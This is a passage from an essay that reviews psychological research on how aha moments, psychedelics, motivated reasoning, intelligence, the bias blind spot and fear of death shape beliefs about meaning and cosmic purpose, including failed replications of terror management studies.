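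Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that people mistake the feeling of solving the anagram for a sign that the claim is true, and that this happens only if the feeling and the claim coincide. However, the delayed group also solved the anagram without seeing the unfinished claim. They could not complete the claim for themselves, and already believing it could not help them find the word. Either difference might explain why the effect disappeared. A cleaner test would show everyone the unfinished claim and delay only the rating. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Laukkonen and colleagues recruited 1,564 people and report excluding 329, yet they analysed 676, and the group sizes they give add up to 559.

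These experiments are fairly good evidence that solving an anagram within a claim raises the claim's truth rating, by up to about one point on a twelve-point scale. They are weaker evidence that the aha moment causes the increase. People rated the claims within moments, so we cannot tell whether anyone's worldview changed.

### False insights

Researchers can also produce aha moments for wrong answers. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, asked 150 students to memorise lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve four anagrams. One anagram was designed to mislead. It looked like a scrambled "gardener", which the list had brought to mind, but its letters spelled "endanger". Students had an aha moment for a wrong answer on 37% of the misleading anagrams and on only 7% to 9% of the others.

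A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the two factors separately and together. When the list suggested the wrong word and the anagram resembled it, people had false insights on 24% of the traps. The rate was 12% with only the list, 7% with only the resemblance, and 9% with neither. So false insights were much more likely when people had an idea in mind and then saw something that seemed to match it.

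People could not easily have recognised these mistakes from the feeling. On a scale from 1 to 10, students rated their false insights 5.8 on average and their correct ones 6.1. In the second experiment, the averages were 5.4 and 6.1.

Outside the laboratory, a book may similarly give a reader an idea that later strikes them as true merely because an event resembles it. For example, a woman who has just read a book about fate meets an old friend on a train and feels that they were meant to meet. A man hears that a kind neighbour has died, soon after reading a book about the indifference of nature, and it strikes him that life is pointless.

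### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

Psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD can make people feel that they have discovered something profound. What they perceive often seems "more real" than ordinary life, as Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) note in *Psychedelics and Consciousness*. If people take such feelings as evidence, their beliefs about reality should change.

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people who were planning to take a psychedelic at a ceremony or retreat. The questionnaire measured how far they rejected physicalism, the view that everything is physical, with questions such as whether there is another realm beyond the physical world. Although 866 people took part, the comparison of beliefs before and after the ceremony includes only 122. Their beliefs had shifted away from physicalism by 0.33 standard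 deviations after four weeks and by 0.46 after six months. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic, the shifts were larger, at 0.53 and 0.73.

The study had no comparison group of people who attended a similar retreat without the drug. Timmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they may have attracted people unusually open to such a change, and that participants may have absorbed the views of those around them. Beliefs changed more in people who had felt emotionally in step with the group, and the strength of this link depended on how much they tended to conform to their peers. We would expect this if the group influenced the change, although a powerful drug experience might also produce both the shared emotion and the new beliefs.

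Timmermann and colleagues also used data from a trial that randomly assigned patients with depression to psilocybin (30 people) or escitalopram, a standard antidepressant (29 people). Beliefs shifted more in the psilocybin group, with a p-value of 0.041. But this came from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Random assignment also does not remove the effect of expectation, because most patients can probably tell when they have taken a full dose of psilocybin.

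The most dramatic figures come from people's memories. In *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, Nayak and Griffiths (2022) surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs, on average eight years earlier. Agreement that the universe is conscious rose from 34% before the experience to 80% after, and agreement that plants can have conscious experience rose from 26% to 61%. Belief in free will stayed at 74%, and superstitions such as broken mirrors bringing bad luck did not increase.

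Nayak and Griffiths argue that people who were just reporting the changes they thought researchers wanted would have changed their answers about free will too. This is only slight evidence against that explanation, because respondents may have expected psychedelics to affect beliefs about consciousness but not free will. Another result casts doubt on their memories. Only 80% recalled agreeing, before the psychedelic experience, that they themselves were capable of conscious experience, compared with 97% who agreed afterwards. Some people probably exaggerated how much they had changed, since it is hard to believe that a fifth of them had not thought they were conscious.

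The recruitment also guaranteed that every participant had changed their mind about something, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how often psychedelics change beliefs, just as a survey of lottery winners cannot be used to estimate how often people win. Nayak and colleagues used the same approach in a later survey. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* (Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern, 2024) reports that in that survey, belief in dualism, the paranormal and widespread consciousness increased, while superstition did not. For *Learning from boundlessness* (2026), Argyri, Fraser and colleagues also advertised for people who had "experienced significant and long-lasting changes from psychedelics", and studied the 90 who responded.

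Following people from before they take the drug avoids both problems. Nayak, White and colleagues did this with people using psilocybin outside the laboratory. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* (Cheung and Yaden, 2024) reports that they found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs. According to the study's title, psilocybin use increased "mind perception", the tendency to see minds in other things, but did not change whether people were atheists or believers. So psilocybin may really make people more likely to attribute consciousness to other things, but the broader conversions in the earlier surveys are probably due in large part to selection and memory.

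One theory is that psychedelics might change beliefs by temporarily weakening a person's confidence in their most general assumptions. New ideas would then be easier to accept, whether or not they were true. By itself, this would move people towards the middle, and Timmermann and colleagues found some movement of this kind. Of those who began as firm dualists, believing that mind and matter are separate, 37% ended with no clear preference. But belief in panpsychism, the view that mind is a fundamental quality of all things, became stronger. Something else must have influenced the direction of change, such as the content of the experience, the people present or what participants had heard about psychedelics beforehand.

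People may also choose psychedelics because of what they already believe, as Jylkkä and colleagues point out. In their survey of 629 users, those who took psychedelics more often were somewhat more likely to regard mind as more fundamental than matter. The questionnaire included the statements "Everything happens for a purpose" and "The Universe unfolds towards a goal", but answers to these did not fit either of the two scales they analysed. Most of this research concerns mind and matter, so it provides little evidence about whether psychedelics affect belief in a cosmic purpose.

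If a retreat full of panpsychists can influence someone, a department full of physicalists can too. A feeling that everything is "just atoms" is no better evidence than a feeling that everything is alive.

### Coherent patterns and felt meaning

In four experiments, Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013) showed people either something orderly or something disorderly, then asked how meaningful their lives were. Two of the experiments used 16 photographs of trees, shown either in a repeating sequence of seasons or in random order. The other two used sets of three words that either had a hidden link, such as "coin, quick, spoon" (silver), or had none, such as "coin, big, tennis". In all four experiments, people who had seen the orderly version reported more meaning in their lives.

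If this result holds, people are treating an irrelevant sense of order as information about their lives. Whether photographs of trees appear in order has no bearing on how well someone's life is going.

In *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016) repeated one experiment of each type. They used the original materials, registered their plans in advance and recruited many more people. Each study had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect slightly smaller than the original.

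| | Original effect (standard deviations) | Original sample | Replication: orderly | Replication: disorderly | Replication sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.37 | 137 | 4.80 (seasonal), 4.68 (other repeating order) | 4.64 | 478 |
| Words | 0.44 | 169 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 291 |

The replication columns show average felt meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the difference for the words was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. For the trees, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.41 points. An effect as large as the original would have been about 0.6 points, so the replication is evidence against an effect of that size but doesn't rule out a small one.

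When Ratner and colleagues combined their two results with the four original ones, they still found a statistically significant average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. That average is hard to trust because the original effects were significantly larger than the replicated ones. It also leaves out three earlier attempts in which Ratner and Burrow used variations on the tree experiment and found no effect. Ratner and colleagues caution that one failed replication does not prove an effect is absent. Still, the larger and better-planned studies found no effect, so for now we should not assume that a few minutes of orderly pictures or words can make life feel more meaningful.

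Making sense of a bereavement is much more personal than looking at trees in the right order, so the failure does not count against the idea that making sense of a bereavement increases people's sense of meaning.

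## Motivated reasoning, and whether intelligence protects against it

Reasoning is motivated when what someone wants to be true changes what they conclude. A bereaved father may want the universe to have a purpose, for example, and a woman who spent years leaving a strict church may want it to have none. Other people can rarely tell whether such a wish has affected someone's conclusion, because several other habits of thought, one of them reasonable, look the same from outside.

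### Motivated reasoning and similar habits

People can show confirmation bias without wanting their belief to be true. A man who is convinced that life has no purpose, and is miserable about it, may still dismiss a good argument that it has one just because the argument conflicts with his belief. Wishful thinking would have led him to accept the argument.

Motivated reasoning includes more than wishful thinking, which is judging something more probable because one would like it to be true. People can also want to reach a conclusion that they would not like to be true. For example, a young philosopher may find a purposeless universe bleak and still want to conclude that we live in one, because her colleagues admire tough-mindedness.

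Rationalization concerns how people look for reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the example of Mitchell, a graduate student who loathes Kant's writing style. When he comes across a harsh critique of Kant, he immediately adopts it as his reason for rejecting Kant's arguments, although he doesn't fully understand Kant or the critics. His dislike of the style is poor evidence that the arguments fail, but it makes him favour that conclusion and then lowers his standards for accepting a justification. The justification he gives doesn't mention his dislike.

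Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two tests for rationalization. Mitchell is probably rationalizing if he would both have been about as confident had he never found that critique and have thought the critique inadequate had he liked Kant's style. The tests can miss cases, since a rationalizer sometimes happens to find an argument good enough to convince anyone.

Starting from a conclusion and then looking for reasons is sometimes legitimate. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine an ice cream manufacturers' group announcing that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who expects the study to be poor and looks for the flaw is legitimately relying on a well-founded prior.

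### Where a wish can act

Someone who hopes the universe has a purpose might ask whether anyone has disproved it, while someone who hopes it doesn't might ask whether anyone has proved it. Nobody has done either, so both get the answer they wanted.

His hope can also influence what he reads. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that thinkers have to decide, often only implicitly, whom to treat as an authority, which arguments to explore and what isn't worth their time. Someone who reads only believers, or only sceptics, could judge every page fairly and still end up with a one-sided collection of arguments.

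He may then examine some arguments harder than others. Most philosophical arguments have a questionable premise somewhere, and he can often find it in an hour. If he searches only the arguments against purpose, those are the ones that will seem flawed.

Finally, he can choose when to stop. Suppose each argument he meets is equally likely to favour either side, and he plans to read five. If he reads all five, most of them will favour purpose half the time. If he instead stops as soon as the arguments for purpose outnumber those against, he will end with a majority for purpose about 69% of the time. That majority is always a single argument, while in the remaining searches the arguments for purpose trail by 2.2 on average. Someone who tracked the margins over many such searches would find that they cancel out, but someone who remembered only which side won would be misled.

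### Why philosophers may rationalize

Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that rationalization is probably common in the professional work of philosophers, on four grounds.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis write in a blog post that rationalization, like crime, requires a motive and an opportunity, and that philosophy provides plenty of both. Students arrive at their first class already attracted to certain kinds of view, such as those that offer order or seem daring. Few philosophical questions allow a straightforward proof or refutation, and many arguments depend on how plausible a premise seems, which a preference can easily affect. This makes rationalization likely but does not show how common it is, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to measure that.

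Schwitzgebel and Ellis then argue that expertise is unlikely to help. Skilled arguers are better at spotting weak arguments, but also at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. An ethicist who wants to steal a library book could probably find a plausible excuse in half a dozen ethical theories. As evidence, they cite experiments on philosophers and research on intelligence and bias. Some of the research on intelligence has held up poorly since they wrote.

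Self-examination is not much of a safeguard either, in their view, because the processes involved are largely unconscious. It could even backfire, since a philosopher who looks for bias, finds none and concludes "I'm being completely objective" may end up more confident than before.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis draw their last argument from history. Kant argued that masturbation was in one respect worse than suicide, and that women and servants should not vote. They suspect that prudishness and prejudice came before his arguments, though they call this speculation. The example is weak evidence, because Kant may have reasoned honestly from assumptions that most people around him shared.

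Some cases count against the idea that people believe what they want to believe. Some philosophers accepted Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, though presumably few had wanted to. Others may start with a biased opinion and later find good grounds for it, so that the belief no longer depends on the bias.

The argument supports the modest conclusion that philosophers should not be confident that their reasoning is free of rationalization, whether they defend a cosmic purpose or deny one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imply that this applies to them too, and that reviewing their own reasoning would not show otherwise.

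### How small biases compound

A philosopher who is only slightly biased at each step can still end up far from the conclusion the evidence supports. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that slight biases can compound if a line of reasoning has many places for them to enter.

Imagine someone who weighs five separate considerations about cosmic purpose. An impartial person would find that they balance exactly, leaving even odds. But this person wants there to be a purpose, and overrates the support that each consideration gives to it by a factor of 1.3. The odds become:

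1 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7 to 1

That is a probability of about 79%. A single tilt of 1.3 would have raised it only from 50% to about 57%, a change the person would hardly notice. For someone who dislikes the idea of a purpose, the same tilts in the other direction would lower the probability to 21%.

The result depends on all five errors pointing the same way. If three favoured purpose and two opposed it, the odds would be only 1.3 to 1. Random errors often cancel out like this, but a wish can push every judgement in the same direction.

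The effect is smaller for a single argument with five premises that must all be true. If the correct probability for each premise is 75% and they are independent, the argument has a 24% chance of being sound. A bias that multiplies the odds of each premise by 1.3 raises this estimate to 32%. So the danger is greatest for people who form an overall view from many separate considerations, as most people probably do with cosmic purpose.

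### Can rationalization be useful?

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends a related habit, mainly as it applies to actions. People do something, work out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopt them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more.

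Cushman thinks that inventing a reason for an action after the fact has a function, even though it looks like a mistake. Instinct, habit and social norms influence what we do, and they contain information we have never put into words. For example, an infant who pulls back from a drop by instinct has no belief about heights. If the infant explained the action by inventing the belief that heights are dangerous, that belief would be true and useful. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction, because the belief did not cause the action but can improve later reasoning.

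The defence works only if the instinct or habit carries information about the question, as it may for some questions about meaning in life. A man who keeps giving up his weekends to teach his neighbour's children to read might reasonably infer that teaching matters to him. It is much less clear how his habits could carry information about whether the universe has a purpose. A theist might reply that God gave people instincts that point towards such a purpose, but that assumes part of what is in dispute.

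Schwitzgebel and Ellis are not convinced that rationalization benefits philosophers as a group. The argument for it is that an unpopular view may never get its best defence without stubborn advocates, and that other philosophers will reject the bad arguments. But philosophers find it hard to judge the quality of arguments, and if many of them have the same preference, their errors will not cancel out. Rationalizers also hide the real basis of their beliefs, so refuting the reason they give will not change their minds, because they will look for another.

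### How a wish might change a belief

In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) compares three mathematical accounts of how people form beliefs. In the simplest, only the prior and the evidence matter. In another, wanting a claim to be true raises its prior, and the person then reasons correctly. Rigoli prefers a third, in which people unconsciously estimate how probable a claim is and then "decide" whether to believe it based on what believing it would bring them.

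The third account resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal recommended this as a way to decide what to believe, whereas Rigoli suggests that people already do something similar without knowing it, and that the resulting belief simply seems true to them.

An invented example shows how the model works. Someone has unconsciously put the probability of a cosmic purpose at 30%, and the values of believing and denying it are as follows:

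| | If there is a purpose | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Believing in a purpose | 10 | 4 |
| Denying it | 0 | 5 |

The expected value of believing is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and that of denying is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. The person therefore believes in a purpose, although the evidence is against it. A philosopher might unconsciously put the probability at 70% but have colleagues who would ridicule the belief. If ridicule lowers both values in the top row by 8, the expected value of believing is 0.2 and that of denying is 1.5, so the philosopher denies that there is a purpose.

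In this model, it makes no difference how good it would be if the universe had a purpose. The person would get that benefit whether or not they believed in a purpose, so it adds the same amount to both rows of the first column. Only the effects of believing count, such as comfort, relief from the fear of death or the approval of friends.

If wishes raise priors, people should generally judge desirable things to be more probable, and Rigoli notes that the evidence for this is mixed. His own model predicts instead that people's judgements will depend on the consequences of being wrong. In a study by Harris and colleagues, participants estimated how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard, and gave higher estimates when the child's father could put up a fence in response to their estimate. Rigoli takes this as support for his model, but participants may have overstated the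 risk to be safe, without believing their own estimates.

The model is also so flexible that a researcher can explain almost any belief by choosing suitable values. Rigoli's contribution is to state precisely what it would mean for motives to shape beliefs. He does not claim to have settled whether they do.

### Separating motives from priors

People often judge an argument more harshly when they disagree with its conclusion. This can be rational even when they have no preference about whether the conclusion is true. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) explains that when people are unsure how reliable a source is, a surprising claim gives them a reason to doubt the source.

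Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that the universe has a purpose, and a stranger claims to have settled the question. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is reliable. If he is, his answer is certainly right, and if he isn't, it is no better than a coin toss. If he says there is a purpose, she should raise the probability that he is reliable to 62%. If he says there is none, she should lower it to 29%, and it makes sense for her to look harder for his mistake. Someone who began at 20% should do the opposite.

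However, her prior does not justify ignoring him. Her belief that there is a purpose should fall from 80% to 57% if he says there is none, and rise to 92% if he says there is one. Her prior therefore does not explain why she would stay at 80% after hearing him deny it.

When believers pick holes in sceptical arguments, or sceptics in religious ones, that alone does not show that their reasoning is motivated. To show that, researchers need to measure people's prior beliefs separately from what they want to be true, or create a situation in which prior beliefs make no difference.

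Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, took the second approach. Participants answered factual questions, such as how admitting refugees had affected violent crime. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants had to judge which.

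By their own account, "higher" and "lower" were equally likely to be true, so the message told them nothing about the source. In Thaler's model, a motive acts like an extra piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

Here the likelihood ratio is 1, so if people trust the source more when they like its message, the motive factor must be responsible, provided they understood the task and reported their beliefs accurately.

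On nine political topics, about 1,000 Americans rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics fell in between. Thaler replicated the main results a year later with a new sample and a preregistered plan.

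This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, although Thaler inferred people's motives from their party rather than asking what they wanted. It also suggests that the compounding example is plausible. If the ratings centred on 50%, a gap of 9 points means that liking or disliking a message changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. Five changes of that size would turn even odds into about 2.5 to 1.

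### Are clever people more biased?

Intelligence could reduce bias by helping people notice bad arguments, or increase it by helping them invent good ones for their own side. It could also improve accuracy without changing bias. For example, less able people might get 60% of a test's questions right when the correct answer suits them and 50% right when it doesn't. If more able people score 80% and 70%, they are more accurate but equally biased, because the gap is still 10 points. They would be more biased only if their gap were larger.

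Stanovich and West studied how intelligence relates to myside bias, the tendency to generate and judge arguments in a way that favours one's own position. In one experiment, they told American students about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other cars. When the car was German, 78% wanted the United States to ban it, but only 51% thought Germany should ban an American car that was just as dangerous. The difference was just as large among more intelligent students.

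The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* summarises this research as showing that myside bias is virtually independent of intelligence in university samples. Students differ less in ability than the general population, which makes any relationship harder to detect. More able people do show less bias when researchers explicitly tell them to set their beliefs aside, as in many logic problems.

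The best-known evidence that ability makes bias worse came from Kahan and colleagues, who called the effect "motivated numeracy". They showed people the results of a fictional study in a table that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of this kind:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
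| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table in which crime had risen in 223 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns and in 107 cities that did not. Those two counts alone suggest that gun control increases crime, but the percentages, which participants had to work out for themselves, suggest the opposite. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the correct answer suited their politics, but no better when it did not. The most numerate people were therefore the most divided, possibly because they used their skill only when the first answer that came to mind was unwelcome.

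Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that replicated this result, six that failed to and three with mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had suggested that the failures were due to small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people, twice the original sample, from a nationally representative American panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They registered their plan in advance, used the original numbers, and tested four political topics in addition to gun control.

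People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110), so political bias was no larger among them. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the bias was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

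This is strong evidence against motivated numeracy on these topics. It does not count against motivated reasoning itself, because most of the effect of politics (8.1 points) remained after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the topic.

Other researchers have found that able people are less biased. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about subjects such as euthanasia and nuclear power on a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5. The average rating was 2.63 for fallacies that supported people's own attitudes and 1.98 for those that opposed them. People who scored higher on a combined measure of scientific reasoning, open-mindedness and willingness to question their intuitions were better at rejecting fallacies on their own side (a correlation of −0.39 with acceptance).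 They were only slightly better at rejecting fallacies on the other side (−0.11), so they favoured their own side less.

This may be partly because most people already rated the opposing fallacies as poor, which left little room for improvement. Marin and colleagues also told participants to be objective and judge only the quality of the justifications, so their task was more like the logic problems, where ability helps, than like the question about the car.

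In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), more numerate people judged two fictional studies more even-handedly, but the test of whether numeracy reduced the influence of people's own attitudes was inconclusive.

All these findings about ability are correlational, and able people differ from others in many ways. Bago and colleagues instead varied how much people could think. They showed Americans arguments about climate change, randomly assigned some to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and let the others think freely. In two studies, thinking freely strengthened the influence of what people already believed about the climate, but not the influence of their political party. Given time, people who doubted human-caused warming agreed more with arguments against it, and people who accepted it agreed less.

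Bago and colleagues think people were probably trying to be accurate and used their prior beliefs to judge unfamiliar claims, but acknowledge that rationalization could produce the same pattern. In either case, thinking longer took the doubters further from the truth, so careful thought can mislead people who start from mistaken beliefs.

None of these studies covered cosmic purpose or meaning in life. From the topics they did cover, we can conclude that intelligence does not reliably protect against bias and probably does not make it worse in general. The second point weakens Schwitzgebel and Ellis's suggestion that expertise might increase rationalization, but their main conclusion does not depend on that suggestion.

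### The bias blind spot

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found this blind spot for many well-known biases and reported that it was, if anything, larger in people with higher cognitive ability. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

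The New Yorker covered the study in an article called "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that the article had confused two claims. West and colleagues found that clever people are no better at recognising their own biases, and perhaps slightly worse. They did not find that clever people are more biased, and wrote that most biases are less common among people of higher ability.

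*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,057 people on the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In the first, participants rated how prone they and the average participant were to various biases on a scale from 1 to 7, giving themselves an average of 4.20 and the average participant 4.73. In both experiments the blind spot was larger in people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability, but the correlation was only 0.20. An earlier study by Scopelliti and colleagues found no relationship between the blind spot and verbal ability, and a small negative one with mathematical ability.

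A larger gap between the two ratings could be accurate if more intelligent people really are less biased. Mandel and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by measuring six biases directly. More intelligent people showed less bias on three of the six. But people who claimed to be less prone than others to a particular bias were generally no less prone to it. The only exception was the halo effect (letting one good quality colour the judgement of other qualities).

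Mandel and colleagues think much of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask about it. Researchers first tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask how much the average participant shows it. Participants naturally agree with what they have just been told about people in general, but they have been told nothing about themselves in particular. Consistent with this, 74% of people in the first experiment rated others above the middle of the scale, and their ratings of themselves varied more. The blind spot may therefore be smaller in ordinary life than in these studies.

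People's opinions of their own objectivity were a poor guide to how biased they were. If a philosopher looks for a wish behind their view of cosmic purpose and finds none, that is little reason to think there isn't one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think people may do better by seeking counterarguments and other points of view, or by making predictions that could prove wrong.

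## Fear of death as a motive for belief

Many beliefs about meaning make death seem less final, so fear of death could be a reason for holding them. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon built terror management theory on this idea in 1986, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support the theory, but larger attempts to repeat them have mostly failed.

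### The theory

The Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory* begins with the instinct for self-preservation, which humans share with other animals. Humans can also think about the future, so they know that they will die, perhaps at any moment. This knowledge could terrify them. According to the theory, they control the terror by adopting a cultural worldview, a shared set of beliefs about reality. *Are we truly special and unique* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) quotes the theory's founders as saying that this worldview offers "meaning, order, and permanence". A believer may expect to live on in heaven, and an atheist may hope to live on through a country, a family or a body of work.

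If a worldview reduces the fear of death, a reminder of death should make people need that worldview more. They should think better of those who share it and worse of those who attack it. Psychologists call the awareness of death that the reminder produces "mortality salience", and the response "worldview defence".

Solomon told Hidden Brain's *We're All Gonna Die* that when he read Becker's claim that the fear of death drives human activity, before he had any data, he knew "in my gut" that it was true at least of his own life. The National Interest's *This Is How the Fear of Death Changes You* reports that an editor then warned the three psychologists that nobody would take their ideas seriously without experiments. They could test their ideas this way, which someone with a sudden conviction about cosmic purpose cannot do.

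### The classic experiment

*Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard method. Researchers ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something neutral, such as watching television. After an unrelated task that creates a delay, everyone reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it, then rates how much they like or agree with each essay and its author. People who wrote about death should like the patriotic essay more, and the critical one less, than the others do.

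Greenberg and colleagues reported this pattern among Americans in 1994. They included the delay because they thought people first push thoughts of death out of their minds, and the thoughts return a little later.

The experiment uses patriotism as an example of a worldview. Even if the result holds, applying it to beliefs about cosmic purpose assumes that people defend those beliefs in the same way they defend their country.

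### Attempts to repeat it

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated the 1994 experiment in 21 labs with 2,220 participants to test whether advice from the original authors makes a replication more likely to succeed. Some labs used a protocol that experts on the theory had approved, and others designed their own. Neither approach replicated the original result, so the researchers could not tell whether the advice helped. Overall, writing about death increased worldview defence by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), so the true effect could be zero or small, but is probably not large.

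Pyszczynski and two other defenders, Chatard and Hirschberger, replied that the team had not followed its own preregistered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each lab. When they analysed only the labs that met this requirement, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 selections of labs and participants in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. Some selections reflected the original authors' view that the effect might appear only among white, American-born people, or only among those who also identified strongly with American culture. All but two of the 45 analyses favoured no effect. In those two, which used less than half of the data, the results were only 1.5 and 1.7 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. With nearly everyone included, the data were about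 ten times as probable if there was no effect as if every lab had the same positive effect.

In the selections that Chatard and colleagues preferred, the estimated effect grew from 0.08 to 0.14 and then 0.18 as the criteria became stricter, as defenders would expect. But the last estimate came from only 225 people, and its interval ran from −0.12 to 0.49. The effect may exist in a narrow group of Americans, but Many Labs 4 included too few of them to tell.

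Smaller replications also failed. Treger and colleagues ran five studies with different samples, and the pooled effects did not differ significantly from zero. They acknowledge that online recruitment or changes in society might explain the result. Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no effect in Norway in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, whose first experiment tested patriotism in 101 people. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues failed to replicate a related experiment from 2001 with 128 volunteers.

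### Correcting hundreds of studies for publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with significant results to be published more often than others. It exaggerates effects, especially when studies are small. Past experiments on mortality salience averaged about 28 people per group. At that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.54 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the expected direction is at least 2.7 times too large. Averaging hundreds of such results does not remove this bias.

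Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, and tried several corrections for that bias. One correction, PET, examines whether smaller studies report larger effects and extends the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It gave an average effect of −0.11, slightly in the wrong direction. A selection model, which estimates how much less likely non-significant results were to be reported and adjusts for the missing ones, gave an average effect of 0.36.

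Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies detected real effects, but most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. They advise future researchers to follow expert guidance strictly and to expect an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations. A study with 28 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. An effect of 0.36 is also more than twice the upper limit of the Many Labs 4 interval.

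Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who helped develop a rival method called z-curve, thinks the corrections conflict mainly because of the data. In *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (Replication Index, 2025), he pointed out that Chen and colleagues had used one dataset to estimate effect sizes and another to estimate how often the studies would succeed if repeated. In *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* (Replication Index), he attributed the difference to a coding error in the first dataset, where F-values had been treated as t-values. When a study compares two groups, F is the square of t. A t-value of 2.5 gives an F-value of 6.25, so treating F as t would make the effect look two and a half times as large.

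| Estimated average effect (standard deviations) | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| PET | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Selection model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Z-curve (positive results only) | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The methods agree much better on the second dataset. If Schimmack is right about the error, the advice to expect an effect of 0.36 is too optimistic. Chen and colleagues suggest 200 people per group, which would detect an effect of 0.36 about 95% of the time but an effect of 0.17 only about 40% of the time.

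The literature may not support even a small average effect. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, Schimmack estimated that only 11% of all tests of the theory, published or not, would have given a significant result. At that rate, up to 43% of the significant results could be false positives. This maximum assumes that the tests detected every real effect. Of 100 tests with 11 significant results, about 94 would then be of effects that don't exist, and 5% of those, or 4.7, would be significant by chance. The confidence interval for the 11% ran from 5% to 21%, and at 5% every significant result could be false.

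This is why *An Average Power Primer* (2026) concludes that more than 800 significant results do not rule out that all of them are false positives. They do not show that all of them are false, either. Schimmack found 15 results too strong to be due to chance or selective reporting, although he notes that errors or fraud could produce them.

### Thinking about death without defending a worldview

One large replication did succeed, but it tested an earlier step in the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, analysed data from 3,447 students in 22 labs across 11 countries. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then read a short article about a renovated hotel before doing a word task, while the others went straight to the task. In one version of the task, they filled in the missing letters in 25 words, six of which could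 be related to death. For example, "COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee".

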